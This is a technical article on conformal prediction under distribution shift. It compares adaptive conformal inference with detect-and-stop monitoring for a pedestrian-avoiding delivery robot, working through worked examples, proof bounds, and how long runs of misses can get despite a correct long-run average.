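# Adaptive conformal inference versus detect-and-stop monitoring under distribution shift

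## Prediction sets and the two responses to changing data

Robots, vehicles and other automated controllers increasingly act on the forecasts of learned predictors, models trained on data to estimate, say, where a pedestrian will be a moment from now. These forecasts are never exact, so a controller that has to keep clear of people needs some measure of how far off they tend to be. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that provides one. Before each outcome is visible, it surrounds the forecast with a *prediction set*, a set of possible outcomes that should contain the actual one with a probability the user picks in advance. A step at which the outcome falls outside the set is a *miss*. The *target miss rate*, written α, is the share of steps the user will accept as misses, for example 0.1.

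That probability is guaranteed only while new data behave like the calibration data. A *distribution shift*, a change after calibration in the process that generates the data, removes the guarantee, often with no outward sign. Engineers have two broad ways to respond. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the system running and resizes the prediction sets, enlarging them after a set misses the true value and shrinking them after a set contains it. Detect-and-stop monitoring runs a statistical test alongside the predictor and switches the system to a simpler behaviour if the test raises an alarm. Both methods come with proofs, but the proofs bound different quantities, and the difference matters when a machine can hurt someone.

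### From scores to sets

Conformal prediction starts from a *nonconformity score*, a number for how badly an outcome fits the prediction. For a position forecast, the natural choice is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. This method fits the predictor on one part of the data and computes the score of each of the n points in the other part, the calibration data. The threshold is the score at rank (1−α)(n+1), rounded up, with the scores sorted from smallest to largest. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

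Suppose there are ten calibration errors, in centimetres: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 15. With α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10. The threshold is the largest error, 15 cm, and the prediction set is a disc of that radius around the forecast position.

A new outcome falls outside the disc only when its error is larger than all ten calibration errors. If nothing sets the new error apart from those ten, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks, so it is the largest with probability 1/11. The disc therefore covers the outcome with probability 10/11, or about 91%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) uses the same argument to show that, with n calibration scores, the new score falls at or below the j-th smallest with probability j/(n+1). Because the recipe rounds the rank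 up, coverage is never below 1−α, and it exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1).

When the calibration set is too small, the only valid prediction set is the one that contains every outcome. With eight scores and α = 0.1, for example, the recipe requires the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the minimum number of scores as (1−α)/α, which is nine for a target miss rate of 0.1 and 99 for 0.01.

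Coverage is the same even when the predictor is poor, because its large calibration errors produce a large disc. However, a robot surrounded by very large discs may have nowhere to go.

### Exchangeability, and how a controller breaks it

Everything above depends on the clause "if nothing sets the new error apart". The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the data would be equally likely in any order. It is weaker than the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from one fixed distribution, because draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but not independent. It still rules out change over time, because then some orders would be more likely than others.

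If people begin to hurry and every prediction error doubles, the 15 cm disc fails whenever the error would previously have been above 7.5 cm, as three of the ten calibration scores were. The miss rate rises from one in eleven to about three in ten, while the robot keeps issuing discs of the same radius with the same nominal 90% coverage.

Some causes of shift lie outside the system. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms as examples for a model that predicts other agents' movements. Lindemann and colleagues add the difference between a simulator, where calibration data are easy to collect, and real streets.

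A controller also causes shift itself, which is harder to eliminate. A robot that uses prediction sets to steer will behave differently from the robot that gathered the calibration data, and the people around it will react to the difference. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The robot's plan depends on the size of the prediction set, but the right size depends on how pedestrians respond to that plan.

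They simulated a car and a pedestrian over 50 time steps of 0.1. They made the test harsh on purpose by having the predictor assume a steady walk, although the pedestrian moved away from the car. When they calibrated on runs without any interaction and then let the car drive, the pedestrian's whole path stayed inside the predicted tube in close to 0% of runs, against a target of 90%. In their second study, with simulated quadcopters that had all learned to avoid one another, there were no collisions under any calibration rule they tried, which they attributed to the shift being small.

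Calibrating only once can leave the miss rate above or below its target. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use the term "endogenous distribution shift" for a change caused by the robot's own new caution. In their simulations, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4% with three vehicles, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles the rate was 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the over-cautious vehicle sometimes ended in deadlock. The 0.3% is low partly because Binny and Dixit set the threshold to cover the largest error in a whole trajectory but counted misses prediction by prediction. The same mismatch makes the 40.4% look worse, because it should have lowered that rate too. Vehicles collided in only 2.3% of the three-vehicle runs, since a miss means that the forecast was off by more than the margin, which does not always lead to a collision.

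### Three meanings of coverage

"The sets have 90% coverage" can mean at least three different things.

The rank argument establishes *coverage averaged over calibration draws*. The figure of 10/11 is a probability over both the ten calibration scores and the new one. As Lindemann and colleagues explain, checking it by experiment would mean drawing a fresh calibration set for every test point, noting whether the prediction set covered that point, and repeating this many times. In practice, a robot's makers calibrate it once, and it uses the resulting threshold from then on.

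*Coverage given the past* is the probability that the next set contains the next outcome, given everything observed so far, including the calibration data. This is the relevant probability for deciding what a robot should do next. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) define the ideal for prediction on a stream of data as keeping this probability at or above 1−α at every step.

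Even if the distribution never changes, split conformal prediction does not guarantee that a particular calibration set will give a threshold with at least 90% coverage. If the ten scores are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold, which is the largest score, has less than 90% coverage whenever all ten fall below that distribution's 90th percentile. This happens with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. By the same reasoning, about 11% of calibrations give a threshold with less than 80% coverage. More data help slowly, because the spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. Marques calculates that it takes 2,429 calibration scores to have a 90% chance of coverage within one percentage point of the 90% target.

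The past data also keep growing once the robot is running. Marques derives the chance that the next set covers its outcome, given only the record of hits and misses since calibration. With the ten scores above, two misses at the start lower this chance from 10/11 to 10/13, about 77%. The calculation assumes that the data distribution has not changed, so the misses are evidence that the ten calibration errors were, by luck, on the small side.

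The *observed share of covered steps* is the number of steps the sets covered divided by the total number of steps, not a probability. Over a whole run, this share is the *long-run coverage*. With a fixed threshold and exchangeable data, the share settles at the coverage given by that particular calibration set, which may not be 90%. ACI brings the share to 1−α even when the data shift.

A method can achieve the correct share and still behave very oddly at single steps. Liang and colleagues show this with sets that contain either every possible outcome or none. If a method repeatedly issues the all-inclusive set nine times and then the empty set once, the observed share is exactly 90%, but coverage given the past is either 1 or 0 at every step. Conversely, if coverage given the past stays close to 1−α at every step, the expected long-run share must also be close to 1−α.

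### Adapt and carry on, or test and stop

ACI and detect-and-stop monitoring are for designers who cannot bound the shift in advance. Those who can have another option in robust conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues survey. It raises the threshold enough to cover any new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do something similar with a bound on how strongly a pedestrian can react to a change of plan. Such bounds are hard to obtain, and for a large shift the threshold can become infinite.

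Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the adaptive response in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. After each step, the algorithm checks whether the set covered the outcome and adjusts a working value of α, so that a miss makes the next set larger and a covered step makes it slightly smaller. The algorithm doesn't test for change or model how the data might change, and the predictor stays in use throughout. Gibbs and Candès prove that the observed share of covered steps approaches 1−α over a long run, whatever process generates the data.

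Detect-and-stop monitoring relies on the calibrated guarantee only until there is evidence that the data have changed. The system uses the original prediction sets while a *change detector* monitors the stream. The detector can use the same ranks that justify the sets. Under exchangeability, a new error should not keep ranking near the top of the calibration errors, so a run of high ranks is evidence of a shift. When the evidence passes a preset level, the detector raises an alarm and the system stops relying on the predictor. It switches to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour such as braking or landing that is safe without the learned predictor. The algorithm of Liang and colleagues instead uses an alarm to restart calibration on fresh data and keeps predicting, which places it nearer to the adaptive response.

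### A delivery robot

The two responses can be compared directly in one example, a small delivery robot that shares its route with pedestrians. At each 0.1-second step, the robot predicts where a nearby pedestrian will be at the next step and draws a disc around that position as its prediction set. It plans its movement to stay out of the disc. At the next step it observes the pedestrian's actual position, and the distance between the actual and predicted positions is the nonconformity score for that step.

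The target miss rate is α = 0.1. When the robot runs ACI, the *step size* γ, which sets how far the working level moves after each outcome, is 0.005. Gibbs and Candès used this value in their experiments because they found that it kept the working level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts they observed. When the robot runs a change detector instead, its fallback is to brake to a halt. An *episode*, one bounded run of the system, is a single crossing that lasts 20 seconds, or 200 steps.

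## How adaptive conformal inference works and what its proof guarantees

Split conformal prediction converts α into a threshold once, at calibration. ACI repeats the conversion at every step, using a *working level*, α(t), that it adjusts after each outcome. The rule from Gibbs and Candès fits on one line:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The term err(t) is 1 if the set at step t missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it. The target α is fixed. At step t, the threshold is the 1−α(t) quantile of the calibration scores, the value that a share 1−α(t) of them do not exceed. A lower working level α(t) therefore gives a larger set.

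For the delivery robot, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a covered step raises the level by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045. Nine covered steps offset one miss, so the level holds steady only when one step in ten is a miss.

### Five steps by hand

Suppose the robot's makers have collected 999 calibration errors, so the threshold is the error at rank 1,000 × (1−α(t)), rounded up. The working level starts at the target. The robot's disc covers the pedestrian once, misses twice, then covers the pedestrian twice more.

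| Step | Working level | Rank of the threshold | Result | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900 | covered | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 900 | miss | −0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 904 | miss | −0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 909 | covered | +0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 908 | covered | +0.0005 |

The level is 0.0925 at the start of step 6. Two misses in a row have moved the threshold up by nine places out of 999, which would usually change the disc's radius only slightly. A large change takes a long run of misses. For example, twenty in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01.

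How the disc grows after misses depends on the size of the calibration set. With only ten calibration errors, the largest of them 15 cm, the radius would stay at 15 cm after one or two straight misses. After a third, the rule would require an eleventh error, which does not exist, so the disc would become infinite.

Gibbs and Candès describe the update as a search for a new working level. After a shift, a level of 0.1 no longer produces a 10% miss rate, but another level may. If pedestrians' movements have become so erratic that 10% of the new errors exceed the 99th percentile of the calibration errors, the right level is 0.01. ACI adjusts the level toward that value using only the record of hits and misses. The search can succeed with finite prediction sets only if the calibration scores span most of the new ones. When most new errors are larger than any in the calibration data, repeated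 misses lower the level to zero and below.

### Moving the threshold itself

A later version of the rule skips the conversion through calibration ranks. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, update the score threshold q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

The sign is reversed because a larger threshold means a larger set, and the step size η now has the same units as the score. With η = 1 cm, a miss increases the radius of the robot's disc by 0.9 cm and a covered step reduces it by 0.1 cm. If the radius starts at 15 cm, the five results in the table would give radii of 14.9, 15.8, 16.7, 16.6 and 16.5 cm.

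ACI is a special case that applies the same rule to the rank of each error instead of the error itself. A rank, expressed as a share of the calibration errors, always lies between 0 and 1, so ACI's guarantee holds however large the errors become. The direct rule needs the errors to have some finite limit b, although the user does not have to know it. After T steps, the observed miss rate then differs from α by at most (b+η)/(ηT). If the robot's forecasts can never be off by more than a metre, this bound is 101/T. The advantage of the direct rule is that the disc grows by a fixed amount per miss and never jumps to infinity.

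### Why the average must come right

The proof for ACI has two steps, and neither uses any property of the data.

The first step of the proof shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1+γ. A negative level corresponds to a quantile above 100%, which no finite threshold provides, so by convention ACI issues the infinite set. That set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss, so the next update must raise the level. The level can therefore drop below zero only after a miss at a level of zero or more, and because one miss lowers it by less than γ, it never falls below −γ. Similarly, the level never exceeds 1+γ, because a level above 1 produces the empty set, which always misses, and the next update must then lower the level.

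The second step adds up all the updates. After T steps,

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses),

which rearranges to

number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

This is an exact count. For the five steps in the table it gives 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.0925)/0.005 = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 misses. The working level is in effect a running tally, since each miss in excess of the target has lowered it by γ. Because the final level lies between −γ and 1+γ, it can differ from the starting level by at most max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + γ. Dividing by T gives the guarantee that Gibbs and Candès state:

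|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the equivalent argument for the direct rule by drawing the gap between the observed miss rate and the target as a curve inside a narrowing band. Whenever the curve passes an inner edge of the band, the next prediction set either contains every possible outcome or is empty, and the resulting hit or miss moves the curve back.

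### What the bound gives for a single crossing

With the robot's settings, the two-sided bound works out to 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T.

| Steps | Running time | Two-sided bound on the gap | Most misses possible | As a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 seconds | 0.905 | 41 | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.181 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 0.018 | 1,021 | 10.2% |

The two-sided bound is useless for a single crossing because every possible miss rate is within 0.905 of 0.1. The bound is this loose because it also limits how *few* misses there can be. Starting at 0.1, the level needs 1,800 covered steps to reach 1, so the robot could run for three minutes without a miss before the rule forced one.

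Too few misses are rarely a safety problem. Limiting excess misses requires only the distance from the starting level down to −γ. Putting α(T+1) = −γ into the exact count gives at most 0.1T + (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 misses, which is 0.1T + 21. A crossing of 200 steps can therefore contain at most 41 misses, about twice the 20 that the target implies. The worst possible sequence of outcomes produces 40, so the bound is nearly tight. It does not restrict when misses occur, so they can arrive in a burst.

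These figures assume one continuous run. If the robot carries its working level over from each crossing to the next, fifty crossings make up 10,000 steps with at most 1,021 misses. If it resets the level to 0.1 each time, each crossing gets its own allowance of 21 extra misses. The bound for fifty crossings then rises to 2,050 misses, and the bound on the miss rate stays at 20.5% however long the robot remains in service.

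A larger step size reduces the allowance, but fewer consecutive misses then make the disc infinite. Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the limit for one crossing from 41 misses to 23, but three straight misses are then enough to make the disc infinite, where it previously took 23 in a row. In *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) rearrange the two-sided bound to find the step size that guarantees a given accuracy over a given number of steps. By their formula, guaranteeing that the robot's miss rate is within one percentage point of the target over 200 steps requires γ = 0.9. A single miss would then lower the level from 0.1 to −0.71, and the next eight discs would be infinite.

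Gibbs and Candès argue that no proof could give a much tighter bound for the same rule without assuming something about the starting level. They consider a smoothed version of the update in which one fixed level would be right throughout. The gap then shrinks roughly as the distance between the starting level and the right level, divided by Tγ. Their general bound has the same form, but uses the largest possible distance instead of the actual one. If a shift moves the right level from 0.1 to 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the rule makes about 0.09/0.005 = 18 misses beyond the target rate while adjusting to the new level.

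### What the proof needs instead of assumptions about the data

The exact count follows from the arithmetic of the rule's own updates, so it would hold even if a pedestrian moved deliberately to spoil every forecast or designers retrained the predictor between steps. This generality is possible only because the guarantee concerns a long-run share. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out that a method that guaranteed coverage at each step without assuming anything about the data would have to issue infinite sets all the time. Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers adopted the long-run share as their goal largely to avoid distributional assumptions.

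The proof rests on two conditions. One is that ACI must be allowed to issue infinite sets. A robot cannot plan around a disc that covers the whole street, so an engineer may want to cap the radius. But if the errors keep exceeding the cap, the disc can miss at every step, and nothing brings the average miss rate back to its target. In *Conformal PID Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version of ACI with such a cap and noted that it no longer had a validity guarantee.

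They also showed how much ACI can rely on infinite sets, using forecasts of Amazon's daily opening share price from 2006 to 2014. At a step size of 0.005, ACI's coverage oscillated noticeably around 90%. At 0.1 it stayed very close to 90%, but only by frequently issuing infinite sets. The direct threshold rule also stayed close to the target with a larger step size, and its corrections were much less drastic.

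An upper limit on the working level does not cause this problem. If the designers keep the level from rising above 0.2, for example, the system never issues an empty set. The number of misses still cannot exceed 0.1T + 21, because holding the level down can only enlarge the sets. However, the lower bound on misses no longer holds, so the robot may be more cautious than its target requires.

The other condition is prompt feedback. Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for settings where each outcome is known before the next prediction, and they listed delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses the case where each outcome arrives τ steps after the forecast. The update splits into τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, the result of step 1 sets the level for step 6, and the result of step 6 sets the level for step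 11, while the result of step 2 affects only steps 7, 12 and so on. Each sequence behaves like ordinary ACI with its own working level and allowance of extra misses.

That would matter a great deal if the robot forecast one second ahead instead of a tenth of a second. It would have ten working levels, and the total allowance would rise from 21 extra misses to 210. A crossing has only 200 steps, so there would be no guarantee for a single crossing. All 200 discs could miss, because each level would get at most 20 updates and it takes 23 misses to push a level from 0.1 to below zero.

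How much a delay hurts in practice depends on the data. El Halabi and Brandt propose comparing the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when each error carried over part of the previous one. It explained performance less well when the errors alternated between calm and volatile periods or between distinct regimes.

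The system never sees some outcomes, for instance when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives an exact count of misses for a related method with delayed and missing outcomes, but the count includes only rounds whose outcomes the system eventually sees, so it would leave out a miss behind the van.

### Behaviour at single steps under mild shift

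The worst-case proof gives no reason to expect good coverage at any particular step. Gibbs and Candès have a second result that does, at the cost of assumptions. They suppose that the environment moves at random among a set of states, each with its own right level, that the calibration data stay fixed, and that ACI has already run long enough to settle down. Under these conditions they bound the average squared gap between α and the actual probability of a miss at a given step. The bound is

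L(1+γ)/γ × (average change in the right level per step) + Lγ/2,

where L measures how sharply the miss probability responds to the working level and equals 1 in the ideal case.

If the environment never changes, the first term disappears. With γ = 0.005, the bound is then 0.0025, and its square root gives a typical gap of at most 5 percentage points. If the right level moves by an average of 0.0001 per step, the bound on the typical gap rises to about 15 points, which is of little use when the target miss rate is 10%. A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best step size depends on how fast the environment changes, which the user usually does not know.

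With a fixed step size, the threshold never converges, even in a stable environment. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* for the direct rule with a fixed predictor and independent draws from one distribution. If the rule runs forever, the probability of coverage is exactly 0 at infinitely many steps and exactly 1 at infinitely many others. These extremes may be very rare when the step size is small, since they require a long run of unusual outcomes. Shrinking the step size over time makes the threshold converge, but a rule with tiny steps responds slowly to a shift.

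### The stock-volatility experiment

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's return. For each day, they forecast volatility using a standard model fitted to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. The nonconformity score was the size of the forecast error divided by the forecast. They compared ACI, with γ = 0.005, against a method that kept its level fixed at 0.1. Both methods calibrated on scores from the latest 1,250 days, so the fixed method also had recent data and lacked only the feedback from its misses.

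Gibbs and Candès examined 12 price series and put four in the main text, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. Its coverage on those four strayed far from 90%, including on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce if each day had an independent 10% probability of a miss. Gibbs and Candès report that ACI also performed well on the other eight. The four series are good evidence that ACI can correct a serious failure, but because they were selected for such failures, they do not show how often the fixed method needs correcting.

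The measure of success was coverage averaged over 500 trading days, about two years. That window should contain around 50 misses. Ten misses in a row would add about nine to that number and lower average coverage by 1.8 percentage points. Random variation over 500 days has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a run of ten misses could pass unnoticed. For the robot, ten misses in a row would mean one second of wrong discs, and 500 steps would span two and a half crossings.

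In a second version of the experiment, Gibbs and Candès used the raw forecast error as the score, without dividing it by the forecast. ACI's coverage then swung much more widely, even over 500-day windows, although the long-run guarantee is the same for both scores. The raw errors grow and shrink with the market, so the right working level keeps moving and ACI lags behind it. A larger step size only partly helped.

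They also tested both methods on the 2020 US presidential election, predicting the vote in roughly 3,000 counties ordered by time zone from east to west. Coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply near time zone changes for the fixed method but stayed near 90% for ACI.

### A guarantee that owes nothing to conformal prediction

The proof only needs the prediction sets to contain every possible outcome when the working level is at or below 0, and to be empty when it is at or above 1. The guarantee comes entirely from the feedback loop. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström write that "There is nothing conformal about ACI", since the bound would still hold if the sets were completely random between those limits.

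Rules that ignore the data can meet the same target, such as Liang and colleagues' repeating cycle of all-inclusive and empty sets. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar cycle as a baseline. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that issues the largest possible set for the first 90% of the steps and the smallest for the rest. More sensible methods can also have this long-run guarantee, such as the truncated form of split conformal prediction that *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) compares with ACI.

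Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström argue that prediction sets should at least be nested, and they do not recommend random sets. Nested means that a set with higher confidence contains every set with lower confidence. Their example of sets that aren't nested is a diagnostic model whose 99% set includes "healthy", whose 90% set excludes it, and whose 70% set includes it again, which would be hard for a doctor to interpret. Nesting also makes ACI's correction work in a consistent direction, because no outcome leaves the set when ACI raises the confidence level.

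Many ordinary methods produce nested sets, such as the prediction intervals of a least-squares regression, without a conformal step. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström tested whether conformal sets worked better than these when both ran under ACI. They used two datasets known to violate exchangeability and a target miss rate of 10%.

In the first pair of tests, the predictors kept learning from each new example. On 9,198 images of handwritten digits, the conformal method missed 10.0% of the time and the non-conformal one 9.2%. The conformal sets contained slightly fewer wrong labels, 0.039 per set against 0.051. In predicting quality scores for 6,397 wines, the two methods had almost the same miss rate and average interval width. The conformal method produced fewer infinite intervals, 0.08% against 0.22%, but took more computation.

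The second pair of tests used predictors trained only once, as a robot's might be. The conformal method had to set aside some of its training data for calibration, and Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström tried every share from 1% to 99%, with 1,000 random splits for each. On the digits, its sets contained about 0.6 wrong labels on average for most calibration sizes, against about 0.05 for the non-conformal method, which could train on all the data. For the wines, they trained on whites and tested on reds. The non-conformal method again did better on a combined measure of width and misses, except when the conformal one used 99% of its data for calibration. Both methods sometimes produced infinite intervals, but every run met ACI's bound.

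Two datasets are too few to show which kind of set is better in general, and Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström call for more tests. Conformal sets also have one clear advantage when the data are exchangeable. A full conformal predictor that updates after each example then makes its errors independently, each with the chosen probability, which is a much stronger property than a correct average error rate.

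Good long-run coverage is not evidence of a good predictor, which is the more important consequence for a safety engineer. Suppose the robot's camera fails and its forecasts become so poor that every finite disc misses. The misses push the working level below zero, where the disc is infinite and must cover the pedestrian. About nine covered steps later, the level returns to zero, and the robot issues a finite disc that misses again. Coverage settles at 90%, as the proof guarantees, although the robot no longer has any useful information about the pedestrian's location.

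## What a correct long-run average still allows

ACI's proof limits how many misses a run can contain but hardly restricts when they occur. For a pedestrian, the timing matters more than the total. If the delivery robot misses every tenth step, each wrong disc lasts a tenth of a second before a correct one replaces it. Twenty misses in a row count the same toward the limit as twenty spread out, but the robot then spends two seconds planning around discs that don't contain the pedestrian.

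### The longest possible burst

Each miss lowers the working level by γ(1−α), which is 0.0045 for the robot. Another miss is possible as long as the level has not dropped below zero, where the disc becomes infinite. A run of misses that begins at level a can therefore last at most

a / (γ(1−α)), rounded down, plus 1

steps. From the usual starting level of 0.1, the quotient is 22.2, so the longest run is 23 steps, or 2.3 seconds. After 22 misses the level is 0.001 and the radius equals the largest of the 999 calibration errors. One still larger error produces the 23rd miss.

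A higher starting level allows a longer run, and covered steps raise the level. Each crossing without a miss adds 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1 to the level.

| Crossings without a miss | Working level | Longest run of misses | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 23 | 2.3 seconds |
| 1 | 0.2 | 45 | 4.5 seconds |
| 5 | 0.6 | 134 | 13.4 seconds |
| 9 | 1.0 | 223 | 22.3 seconds |

The highest level in the proof, 1+γ = 1.005, would allow 224 misses in a row. The robot cannot quite reach that level, because a covered step adds only 0.0005 and any level of 1 or more forces a miss. The true maximum is therefore 223 misses in a row, which is still longer than a 200-step crossing.

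### Nine covered crossings and one missed

Suppose the robot carries its working level from one crossing to the next, and nine crossings pass without a miss. The level rises from 0.1 to 1.0. In the tenth crossing every disc misses, and the 200 misses lower the level back to 0.1. The ten crossings contain 200 misses in 2,000 steps, which is exactly 10%. The sequence could repeat forever with the same average, and the robot would never issue an infinite disc.

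The tenth crossing does not require terrible forecasts. Its first prediction set is empty, so the first step is certain to be a miss. The disc then grows with every miss, but by the last step its radius is only the 896th smallest of the 999 calibration errors. About one calibration error in ten was larger than that, and errors that large at every step would leave the pedestrian outside every disc.

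Even forecast errors of typical size would cause a long run of misses under ACI. If every error in the tenth crossing equalled the median calibration error, a robot with a fixed threshold would cover all 200 steps, but one using ACI would miss the first 111. The nine quiet crossings before it would have shrunk ACI's disc to almost nothing.

The proof allows this sequence, but the quiet period makes it unlikely. Towards the end of the ninth crossing, the robot's prediction region covers the pedestrian only if the forecast error is about as small as the smallest in the calibration data. People standing still at the kerb might be that predictable, but few others would be.

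Designers can prevent the longest runs of misses by resetting the level to 0.1 before each crossing, which limits any run within a crossing to 40 steps. The limit is higher than 23 because covered steps early in the crossing can still raise the level. Resetting also weakens the bound on the long-run average. Capping the level at 0.2 instead allows runs of up to 45 steps but keeps the tighter limit on excess misses.

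A stricter limit on the running total of misses would not help. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a rule under which the number of misses may never exceed α times the number of steps so far. With α = 0.1, this forces the first nine sets to contain every outcome. The nine-to-one sequence still obeys the rule throughout. It starts the tenth crossing with 180 allowed misses unused, the limit rises by 20 during the crossing, and the sequence reaches the limit only on the final step. Liu notes that the rule does not imply coverage over a rolling window. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for time-series prediction, makes the same point about exact long-run coverage.

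### Recovery from an ordinary shift

Gibbs and Candès analyse a much less contrived case using a smoothed update, which replaces each actual hit or miss with the probability of a miss. In their example, one fixed level is right throughout, but ACI starts from a different level. They assume that the miss probability rises linearly from 0 at level 0 to α at the right level, then linearly to 1 at level 1.

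A sudden shift puts the robot in the same position. Suppose pedestrians become more erratic, and the right level falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and stays there. The robot is still using 0.1, so its miss probability jumps to

0.1 + (0.9/0.99) × (0.1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.182.

At each step the level falls by γ times the miss probability's excess over the 10% target, and the miss probability falls by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, times as much as the level. Each step therefore multiplies the excess by 1 − 0.91 × 0.005 ≈ 0.9955, so the excess halves in about 152 steps, which is 15 seconds, or three quarters of a crossing.

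| Crossing after the shift | Average miss rate | Expected misses above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.4% | 10.8 |
| Second | 12.2% | 4.3 |
| Third | 10.9% | 1.7 |

The shape of the curve determines only how quickly the extra misses arrive, and they eventually add up to the 18 calculated earlier. If every new error is close to the 99th percentile of the calibration errors or beyond it, almost every disc misses at first, and the level can reach 0.01 after 20 straight misses. The shift then has the same effect on the long-run average, but it produces a two-second burst of misses instead of a slightly higher miss rate over a minute.

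While the pedestrians remain erratic, nothing offsets these misses, and a longer run only reduces their effect on the average. When calmer pedestrians return, the level climbs back and the robot makes 18 fewer misses than its target implies. On a street that alternates between calm and erratic periods, the average miss rate can therefore match the target exactly, even though the excess misses occur in the erratic periods, when the robot most needs good discs.

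A larger step size speeds up recovery. With γ = 0.05, the excess halves every 15 steps and the extra misses total 1.8. But each miss also lowers the level by 0.045, more than four times the right level of 0.01. Once the robot has adapted, almost every miss would make the disc infinite, typically for most of a second.

### The gap of an average and the average of gaps

Liang and colleagues distinguish two measures of coverage error to explain how a perfect average can coexist with poor coverage at single steps. Both use the probability of coverage at each step, given everything observed so far. The gap of the average is the absolute difference between the average of these probabilities over the run and the target, 1−α. The average of the gaps is the average absolute difference between each step's probability and 1−α. If the target is 90%, and coverage is 100% on half the steps and 80% on the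 other half, the gap of the average is zero and the average of the gaps is 10 percentage points.

The gap between average coverage and the target is never larger than the average of the gaps at each step, and it can be much smaller. With a 90% target, the repeating cycle of nine unlimited sets and one empty set has average coverage of exactly 90%, so the gap in average coverage is zero. But coverage is 10 points too high at nine steps and 90 points too low at the tenth, so the average of the gaps is (9 × 10 + 90)/10 = 18 points.

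No method that issues only empty or unlimited sets can do well on that measure. Its coverage at every step is 0 or 1, so for any α up to one half the gap is at least α. Choosing the sets at random does not help. A robot that issues an unlimited set with probability 0.9, and an empty set otherwise, has 90% coverage before it makes the random choice. But Liang and colleagues measure coverage after that choice, when an empty set has 0% coverage.

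The average gap is the better measure of coverage at single steps, but it ignores the order of the steps. If coverage is certain in nine crossings and impossible in the tenth, the average gap is 18 points, the same as for the repeating cycle. The misses are a second apart in the cycle, but here they fill a whole crossing. If coverage is exactly 90% in 49 crossings and zero in the fiftieth, the average gap is only 1.8 points. A method such as DriftOCP, which Liang and colleagues designed to keep this average low, could therefore still perform very badly in one crossing.

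*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* proves that holding the long-run average closer to its target can do harm at single steps. Even if an ideal predictor has exactly 90% coverage at every step, its number of misses after T steps varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.09T). For the robot, this reaches 21 misses after 4,900 steps, or about eight minutes. ACI allows at most 21 misses above the one-in-ten target over a run of any length. An ideal predictor would often exceed that limit in longer runs, so ACI can stay within it only by departing from the ideal sets.

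According to the paper, this trade-off begins when a method forces the observed miss rate towards its target faster than 1/√T. At a rate of 1/√T, the method can still match split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are stable. At faster rates, its errors in single-step coverage must accumulate faster too. ACI with a fixed step size guarantees convergence at a rate of 1/T, so the trade-off applies to it.

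One method that achieves the best possible trade-off uses ordinary split conformal sets until the count of misses is about to leave its permitted range. It then outputs a set containing every possible value to prevent a miss, or an empty set to force one. The empty set helps keep the long-run average on target but does nothing to protect a pedestrian.

### How misses fall in practice

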